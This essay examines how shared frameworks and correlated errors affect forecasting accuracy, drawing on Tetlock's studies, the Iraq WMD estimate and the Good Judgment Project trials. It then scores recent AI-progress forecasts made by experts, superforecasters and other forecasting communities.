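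The Delphi method, which the MIT study of AI risks used, keeps answers anonymous to reduce social pressure while preserving some benefits of discussion. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright that found Delphi usually did better than both separate individuals and ordinary discussion groups. However, anonymity prevents participants from giving more weight to the person with the best record. Delphi also can't remove errors that participants shared from the start.

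Knowledgeable people often change their answers less under social influence, which suggests another approach. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes accounting for such differences when combining people's estimates. That may work for factual questions, but it is riskier for AGI, where someone may refuse to change her forecast because she has staked her reputation on a date.

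Forecasters can also name their sources and say how much each one affected the final number. Even rough weights, such as "half of this is METR's trend and a quarter is Lifland's view", would let a reader estimate how much the forecast overlaps with others.

An analyst can group forecasts by framework before averaging them. For example, ten people might extrapolate METR's time horizon and say 2030, while two use compute models and say 2036, and one uses base rates and says 2060.

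| Method of averaging | Weight on the time-horizon group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 77% | 2033 |
| Every framework counts equally | 33% | 2042 |
| Each group counts by its effective number, with r = 0.6 inside groups | 41% | 2040 |

The third method treats the ten time-horizon forecasters as 1.6 judgments, the two compute modellers as 1.25 and the base-rate forecaster as one. It assumes that errors in different groups are unrelated, which probably overstates their independence. The analyst's choice of groups also affects the result. Splitting the time-horizon group in two gives it more weight, and one person with an unusual framework can count for as much as ten careful forecasters who share one. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the forecast dates, and show how the result changes under other reasonable groupings.

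### Estimating r from resolved questions

An analyst who has enough resolved questions doesn't need to calculate the correlation for every pair of forecasters. The effective number is the average individual squared error, across all the questions, divided by the crowd's average squared error. If the forecasters are about equally reliable, then

r = (n/m − 1) / (n − 1)

For the three AGI forecasts, the ratio is 86.67/36, or 2.4, before the discussion and 36.67/36, or 1.02, after it. One question is far too few for a real estimate, but in this example convergence reduces the three forecasts from the equivalent of more than two independent judgments to barely more than one. This method also counts a bias that everyone shares as part of the common error, whereas an ordinary correlation ignores an error that is the same size every time.

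The method works best with questions about quantities, such as the longest time horizon METR will have measured by the end of the year. Yes-or-no questions can mislead because two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens. The method would count them as one, though neither made a mistake. Some statistical models avoid this problem by separating bias, information and noise.

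Estimates of r are uncertain even with suitable questions. If one pair of forecasters has a measured correlation of 0.3 over 100 independent questions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. If the whole group's correlation were in that range, the ceiling on its number of independent judgments could be from two to nine. With only ten questions, the interval runs from below zero to nearly 0.8.

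Questions about AI are rarely independent. If progress is faster than expected one year, forecasts of benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenue may all turn out too low. Fifty questions might therefore provide only a few separate tests of the forecasters' shared assumptions. Measuring r over several years would help, but by then the forecasters may have changed their frameworks.

AGI can arrive at most once under each definition, and a correlation measured on short-range questions may not apply to AGI forecasts. Two forecasters could make unrelated errors about next quarter's benchmarks and exactly the same error about whether automated research will speed up progress. For now, an analyst can only try a range of values for r. A panel of 50 experts counts as 8.5 independent judgments if r is 0.1, and as 1.6 if r is 0.6.

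## Measuring the effect of frameworks on political forecasts

Political forecasters, unlike most AI forecasters, have made thousands of forecasts on questions that have since resolved. Researchers have also run randomised trials in which they taught a forecasting method to some people but not others, then compared their scores. This research provides the best measurements so far of how much a shared way of thinking improves or worsens the forecasts of people who use it, though it doesn't show whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

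### Hedgehogs and foxes

During the Cold War, the psychologist Philip Tetlock sat on a committee where renowned experts on the Soviet Union contradicted one another and ignored each other's arguments. This led him to test expert predictions, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). He collected forecasts for about 20 years from 284 people who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

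Accounts of the study give two figures for its size, and both are probably right because one counts questions answered and the other counts the estimates made for each question. PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019) gives roughly 28,000 predictions made between 1984 and 2003, while *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* gives 82,361 probability estimates. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, a set of notes named after the book, that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450 questions answered.

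The experts did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than a statistical model. But an expert can know a good deal and still score badly if she is overconfident. Suppose she gives one outcome an 80% chance and two others 10% each. If the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, she scores 0.06 when her favourite happens and 1.46 when it doesn't, where lower is better. Someone who gives each outcome an equal chance always scores 0.67, and the expert has to be right 57% of the time to match that. If she is right half the time, she gets a worse score, even though a guesser would be right only a third of the time. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the book's major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

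Some experts did much worse than others. Tetlock used a questionnaire about how they think to place them on a scale from "hedgehog" to "fox", names taken from an old Greek saying. As he explained to WNYC Studios, a hedgehog knows one big thing and tries to fit everything into a single framework, while a fox knows many little things and takes ideas from wherever they seem useful. Foxes were significantly more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, where they knew enough to explain away awkward facts and the years of uncertainty left more room for theorizing. Whether an expert was on the left or the right made little difference, so in this study how tightly people held a framework mattered more than which one they held.

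Forecasters with the biggest media profiles were also "especially bad", according to a summary of the book on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap. Fame may have made them careless, but producers and editors may also choose hedgehogs because they prefer guests with one bold story. Either way, someone who learns about a subject from its most-quoted experts will hear worse forecasts than the profession could provide.

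When their forecasts failed, many experts defended the theory behind them. They said that the event had almost happened, that an outside shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake, since it was safer to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, recorded another defence, which was that they would be proved right later. Any of these defences can be true, but the experts showed bias in using them, since they seldom admitted that a successful forecast had almost been wrong.

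The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out questions experts would find too easy, so his results understate what experts know. This is a fair objection to comparing experts with chance. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, also notes that experts forecast badly but others did worse, including undergraduates who had read short briefings. But Caplan's objection doesn't explain why foxes beat hedgehogs on the same questions.

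Hedgehogs defended their bolder forecasts by saying they cared more about not missing a war or a collapse. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores for the difficulty of the questions and for the errors each expert most wanted to avoid, which narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but didn't close it. A harder problem is that he didn't assign experts to be hedgehogs or foxes. People who like a single big theory may differ from foxes in other ways that affect their accuracy, so the study can't show how much a hedgehog would gain by adopting a second framework.

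### The end of the Soviet Union

Western scholars of the Soviet Union argued for decades about how the country worked. In the totalitarian model, which Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski set out in the 1950s, one party ruled through ideology, police terror and control of the economy. Pluralists such as Jerry Hough replied that ministries, regions and professions competed for influence inside the state. Although they disagreed about much else, both camps expected the country to last, the first because the state could crush its opponents and the second because it could adapt. An analyst who counted these as independent judgments would have been badly misled, since their errors were nearly the same.

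A few people did expect the Soviet Union to collapse. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1970 essay whether it would survive until 1984, and he thought a war with China would break it apart. In 1976 the French scholar Emmanuel Todd predicted its fall, partly because infant mortality was rising, which is very unusual in an industrial country. Amalrik was right that the state was weak and its nationalities were discontented, but the war never came and he was several years early. Todd's evidence looks better in hindsight because anyone could have checked it at the time. But people have predicted the end of many states, and if we look only at one that collapsed, we will find only the forecasters who turned out to be right.

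So it is hard to say how much blame the other scholars deserve. Slow growth, poor health and national resentment were all knowable by 1985. Nobody could have known that Mikhail Gorbachev would loosen the party's control as far as he did, or that hardliners would attempt a coup in August 1991 and fail. A forecaster who knew only that the state had lasted 63 years since 1922 could have used Laplace's formula, which gives

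6 / (63 + 6 + 1) = 8.6%

for the chance of its ending within six years. If an expert in 1985 said 9%, the collapse doesn't prove her wrong. If she said 1%, her framework had made her far more certain than the bare record justified. The collapse favours the first forecast over the second by nine to one, which is useful evidence about the two forecasters but still comes from a single event. Few scholars wrote down a probability, so for most of them nobody can make even this comparison.

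### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

The American intelligence agencies' failure over Iraq is better documented. In October 2002 they issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no chemical or biological stockpiles. A presidential commission later concluded that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about these weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

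The fullest account of how this happened is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). It found that analysts, intelligence collectors and managers all presumed that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme. The committee called this presumption "a hypothesis in search of evidence". They presumed it because Iraq had lied about its weapons before 1991 and its progress towards a nuclear bomb had surprised the agencies. When United Nations inspectors left in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information and began looking for signs of the revival they expected.

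Analysts used the framework to interpret ambiguous facts. All the suspicious equipment Iraq was buying had ordinary military or industrial uses, but the estimate treated it as part of a nuclear programme. Most of the reporting on mobile biological laboratories came from one human source whom the agencies had never been able to question directly. Where the estimate mentioned gaps in the evidence, it sometimes implied that the programmes were even larger than they looked, because Iraq was so good at hiding them.

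That last assumption can make a belief almost impossible to correct. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has a weapons programme, and a search would find nothing suspicious 50% of the time if the programme existed and 90% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, one fruitless search should lower her estimate to 69%, and three should lower it to 41%. But if she assumes that Iraq can hide anything, a fruitless search is equally likely with or without a programme, so her estimate stays at 80% however many searches fail. The WMD Commission, the presidential body that gave the "dead wrong" verdict, similarly concluded that analysts had required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, according to excerpts on the website OnTheIssues.

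The Senate committee's summary, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, also criticises analysts for "layering", or building new judgments on old ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. If three judgments each have an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is 51%, but an analyst who treats the first two as facts will report 80%.

Several agencies signed the estimate, but it contained far fewer independent judgments than the number of agencies suggests. Its managers started work by 12 September and had it approved on 1 October, though they would have liked about three months. To save time, they took wording from existing papers, and the document built on twelve earlier ones. They didn't ask outside experts to review it. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen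 chorus". He may have been right, because nearly everyone held the same view, but that was a reason to look for someone who disagreed. The estimate did record some dissents. For example, the Air Force thought that delivering biological weapons was a possible use for Iraq's small drones but not the most likely one. The committee judged that this view fitted the evidence better than the main text did.

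The committee's staff, many of them former analysts, tried to ignore what they had learned since the war when judging the evidence. They concluded that it had been reasonable to suspect Iraq of keeping its old weapons, but not to state that it "has" them. This approach helps separate bad forecasts from unlucky ones. An estimate that said Iraq probably had the weapons and made clear how little anyone knew would still have favored the wrong conclusion, but it would have described the evidence honestly. The staff could not completely forget the answer, though, and may have judged the estimate more harshly because of it.

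The reviews also left open the possibility that analysts wrote what they sensed their superiors wanted, which could have produced the same document as a shared assumption. The committee found no evidence that political pressure caused the exaggeration, and the commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. But Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggests undue influence, without proving it. After the commission reported, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that readers still couldn't tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard.

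Governments rarely order 500-page reviews of estimates that turned out to be right, though these may have come from the same hurried drafting and lack of outside review. The Iraq case therefore shows how a shared framework can mislead people, but not how often it does. In one small comparison within the case, the committee found the judgments about Iraq's banned ballistic missiles reasonable, although the same agencies wrote them to the same deadline. The shared presumption seems to have done most harm where direct evidence was scarce.

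### Randomised trials of a shared method

The intelligence agencies responded to the failure partly by setting up the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). From 2011 to 2015 it ran tournaments in which university teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won, and it also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

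In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive no training, training in building scenarios, or training in probability. The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors. Separately, the researchers assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 that discussed questions online. In the second year, they repeated the more successful arrangements.

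These are the average Brier scores in the middle two weeks of each question. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always said 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

| | Year 1, no training | Year 1, probability training | Year 2, no training | Year 2, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 | – | – |
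| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training by itself reduced the error by 8% to 10%, and teamwork by itself by about 18%. People who had both did 25% better than untrained people working alone in the first year and 28% better in the second. In the last week of a question in the second year, though, trained and untrained teams had the same score. Among people who worked alone, probability training consistently improved scores over the four years of the tournament, by 6% to 12%.

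This is the best evidence that a shared method can make forecasts more accurate. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the trained group was no cleverer or keener at the start than the untrained one. The benefits of training remained after Mellers and colleagues allowed for when people forecast and how often they updated, so those differences can't fully explain the results. "Teamwork" is a slightly misleading name for what the second group received, because the researchers also taught team members how to criticise each other constructively and demand good evidence.

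At first the course taught only forecasting methods. In later years the researchers added a political science module on the influence of key players, norms and institutions. In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled the principles behind each of their explanations. Those who cited comparison cases and base rates tended to be more accurate, but those who cited the political principles did not. This finding is only correlational, because forecasters chose their own labels, but it fits Tetlock's earlier result. It seems safer for forecasters to share a habit of checking base rates than a theory of politics.

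Even a good method can lead all the forecasters who use it to the same error. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a confrontation in the South or East China Sea that killed at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at around 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the question resolved as "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question (equivalent to a forecast of roughly 15%), worse than the 1.31 (roughly 19%) of untrained people working alone. This result is not a reason to abandon the method, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, but the method would have looked terrible to anyone who judged it by this question alone.

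Mellers and colleagues say the results strongly contradict the advice to keep forecasters independent. This is true for individual accuracy, which they measured, but the trial doesn't settle how to build the most accurate crowd.

After the first year, the researchers put the 60 top performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the second year, their score in the middle two weeks was 0.19, against 0.28 for ordinary trained teams, where lower is more accurate. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that they did not fall back towards the average in either of the two following years, so their early success wasn't just luck. But the researchers didn't assign them at random, and they also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams. We therefore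 can't tell from their scores how much the elite teams added to the talent and effort their members brought. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness as well as to training and teamwork.

### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster's score can improve through less bias, more information or less noise, and the score alone doesn't show which. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a model that separates the three. Bias is a consistent tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Information is how well a forecaster's reading of the evidence tracks the outcome. Noise is variation in her forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

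They illustrate the difference with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads is 25%. Someone who sees the first toss will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and her forecasts vary because she has information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will give the same two answers equally often, but the variation is noise. Someone who sees no toss and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will always say 36%, which is bias.

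For real events, the model imagines that all the relevant evidence adds up to a single quantity, Z*, and that the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster has her own imperfect reading of it, Z. Then

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Z* has a variance of 1, so perfect information is also 1. The forecaster doesn't know about her own bias or noise, so she states the probability

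p = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Nobody observes Z or Z*. Satopää and colleagues estimated the three quantities for each group from its forecasts on 87 to 191 questions, 30 days before each one resolved. They then calculated how much each quantity contributed to the difference in expected Brier score between two groups. The answer depends on which quantity one changes first, so they averaged over all six possible orders.

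| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters, compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

(Each figure is a percentage of the comparison group's expected error.)

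Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to correct biases. Teamwork also reduced noise, gave forecasters more information, and was the only intervention that clearly made them less biased. This may be because the researchers had warned teams about groupthink and told them to question each other. The CIA also taught its new analysts to question key assumptions, but according to the Senate committee, the agencies didn't use their formal procedures for doing so in 2002. Unlike the agencies, the tournament teams soon saw a score for every forecast.

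Superforecasters did better than trained teams on bias, information and noise, though the model gives only a 73% chance that they really were less biased. For organisations that want better forecasts, the most useful result may be that noise accounted for about half of all the error.

"Noise" has a broader meaning in the model than in ordinary speech. If a forecaster's probabilities are too extreme in both directions, the model counts her overconfidence as noise rather than bias, because her errors don't consistently favour "yes" or "no". A hedgehog who is confidently wrong about Russia in one direction and about China in the other would look noisy, even if the same rigid theory caused both mistakes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise, but averaging would do little about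 this kind of noise if a whole community held the same theory.

### How far the results apply to AI

The trials' findings probably apply quite well to short-range AI questions, such as whether a company will release a model by March or whether a benchmark score will pass 80% this year. These questions have deadlines and clear answers, and forecasters can learn from their scores. A short course in base rates and a team that argues well should help with them too. Cotra said she might have given meaningfully different numbers for her 2020 report on another day, and a more disciplined procedure could reduce even that kind of noise.

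AGI timelines are much longer than the tournament's questions. The questions in Mellers and colleagues' study stayed open for 102 days on average, and a 20-year forecast is about 70 times as long. Satopää and colleagues left out questions that were open for more than 180 days. The evidence that a shared method helps therefore comes from short questions. The main warning about rigid frameworks comes from Tetlock's study, which did include forecasts several years ahead. The experts with one big theory did worst on those.

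Base rates are also harder to use for AI than for politics. In the tournament data, Satopää and colleagues defined "yes" as a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Nearly all the groups expected too much change. An untrained forecaster's typical bias would have led someone with no other information to forecast about 33% instead of 19%, so the advice to expect less change was good. In AI, the status quo is unclear. If time horizons have doubled every few months for years, "no change" could mean that the horizon stays where it is or that it keeps doubling. Expecting less change could therefore make AI forecasts worse even though it improves political ones, so superforecasters' record on AI has to be scored separately.

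AGI also has no close precedent, so many forecasters extend a trend instead. A forecaster who extends METR's trend by a fixed rule is behaving like one of the simple algorithms that beat the experts in Tetlock's study, so relying on the trend doesn't by itself make her a hedgehog. She becomes more like one when progress departs from the trend and she finds a reason to keep her predicted date.

The model of bias and noise can't settle the matter either. Satopää and colleagues say that separating the two from forecasts of a single event is arguably impossible, and the arrival of AGI under any one definition is a single event. If everyone's median turns out to be ten years early, that alone won't show whether the community always expects AI progress too soon or was unlucky once. Dozens of shorter-term AI questions would help, but the model also assumes that questions are largely independent,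 and the answers to AI questions often move together. The assumption was roughly true in the tournament, where questions covered topics as unrelated as bond yields and the Syrian civil war, and the correlation between forecasts on different questions averaged 0.12.

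## Scoring the AI forecasts of different communities

Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions, and AI researchers earned theirs by building the technology, so neither reputation shows who forecasts AI progress best. Enough AI questions have now resolved for a first comparison, which can also take in company leaders, AI safety researchers and sceptics. To make it fair, a scorer should:

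- fix the questions, and how they will resolve, before anyone knows the answers;
- use each forecast as the person first recorded it, with its date;
- score every group on the same questions;
- report how uncertain the result is.

The date of a forecast matters because answering a few weeks later can make a forecaster look much more accurate. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey about AI progress in 2025 that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this score was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered in January gave much higher forecasts, but o3's score was public by then.

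### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 comes closest to following all four rules, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions years before the outcomes. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which were 0.18 standard deviations apart. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

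On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
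| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier score is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts and (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters. The logarithmic penalty, which is the logarithmic score without its minus sign, is 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters look slightly worse than the experts by the Brier score and much worse by the logarithmic one. The Brier score can't go above 1, and both groups scored close to that, so their scores couldn't differ much. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and the gap between two forecasters depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. The experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so the gap is the natural logarithm of 3.7, or about 1.32. Forecasts of 86% and 23% would have produced the same logarithmic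 gap, but a Brier gap of 0.57 instead of 0.12. The logarithmic score seems more useful here, because a government might prepare for something with a 9% chance and ignore something with a 2% chance.

If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored better, but only by 0.007 on the Brier score or 0.07 on the logarithmic score. To offset their loss on the Olympiad question, they would need about 17 similar questions where the event didn't happen under the Brier score, and about 20 under the logarithmic score. The two rules therefore nearly agree on the size of the loss relative to the possible gain, although the loss is a much larger number under the logarithmic score.

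The Olympiad result favours the experts' probability over the superforecasters' by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the questions aren't independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results. Treating them as a single test gives only about 2.8 to 1 in the experts' favour.

The two groups tied across all 38 questions, but the experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.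 The experts might have come out ahead in a tournament with more AI questions and fewer climate ones.

Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that move slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

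The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run risk estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in 2025

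The 2025 survey, which was open both before and after o3 was announced, had 421 respondents, who mostly came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they resemble the AI safety community more than the average AI researcher. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting values in its comparison include o3's scores.

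| Question | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
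| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents forecast benchmark scores well, with their largest miss on Cybench. They predicted barely half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure for OpenAI that dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would give only $19 billion. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been much closer than the median respondent's.

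Three further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. The median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

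Among this survey's respondents, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about the same. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey can't be used to rank communities because no panel of superforecasters answered it.

Cotra, who came third, found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She remarked that AI forecasters are usually thought to make the opposite errors.

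### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) tries to rank communities by the accuracy of their AI forecasts. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and belongs to the LEAP expert panel, so he is scoring himself and his peers. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his finding that progress exceeded most forecasts favors that argument.

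He joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

| Question about the end of 2026 | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
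| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic only) |

The FrontierMath forecasts can also be loosely compared with the AI Digest survey. By January 2025, the survey's median respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of the year. Todd had seven more months of evidence and was forecasting for a date one year later, but his forecast was lower, and most of the panel's forecasts were lower still. On this benchmark, the self-selected newsletter readers did far better than the panel.

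Todd's claim that most forecasters expected time horizons of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI had reached this in April, needs more care. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May, exceeded the public's median but not the other two, with almost eight months of the year left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so the last few respondents could have seen the result.

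His ranking of superforecasters below experts holds for the tournament's AI questions, but it may already be out of date. In the same 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take under six months if horizons double every four months and under ten if they double every seven. If either trend continues, all three median forecasts will be too late, and the superforecasters' will be the closest.

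Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Revenue is the one measure on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic. By his count, three of his formal forecasts landed inside the ranges he gave and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and the two misses probably have a common cause. He says that in early 2025 he often set his numbers halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it.

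### Mathematical results that nobody has finished checking

The largest apparent miss by AI researchers concerns mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem" within 27 years, or by around 2050. (The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.) In the December 2024 survey, by Todd's account, that date moved later, to about 2054, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, to 2042. Machines that can do every task can presumably solve old mathematics problems too, so the two dates are inconsistent.

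In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium problems. Todd says AI "seems to have" solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. Until then, a scorer should leave every question about Millennium problems open. Todd is less cautious when he says AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, which the *Economist* headline he links to reports as OpenAI's claim.

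Other mathematicians had barely begun to examine those solutions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses within days of the release on 6 October, and its hosts describe them as gut feelings. Roman Sauer wrote that he was stunned to find one of his own tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. His reaction is good evidence that the work is interesting, but he doesn't claim to have checked it. By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, among those resolved with substantial help from AI. The paper is a draft for a workshop discussion, so it shows that some mathematicians accept the results but doesn't establish that the proofs are correct.

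Some earlier results have stronger evidence behind them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling it "arguably the best known problem" in its subfield. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later human researchers had adapted the proof to disprove another major conjecture. Reusing a proof requires understanding it, so the reuse is much better evidence than admiration.

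Whether any of this counts depends on how the question is worded. The unit distance conjecture was a long-standing unsolved problem, so a scorer could say that AI reached the AI Impacts milestone about 28 years before the researchers' date. A stricter scorer could say that the conjecture isn't in the same class as a Millennium problem and wait for a result that is. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. A June 2026 copy of the page shows a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Even if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, the question could stay open for years, and the proof might never count if people helped too much.

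LEAP asked the easier question of whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist with one by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the experts' median as 60%. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts were at 81% and another quarter at 30%. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, those forecasts will get Brier scores of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49 respectively. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, which would score 0.86 if the proof holds up. If it fails and no other succeeds in time, he will score 0.005, which is nearly perfect.

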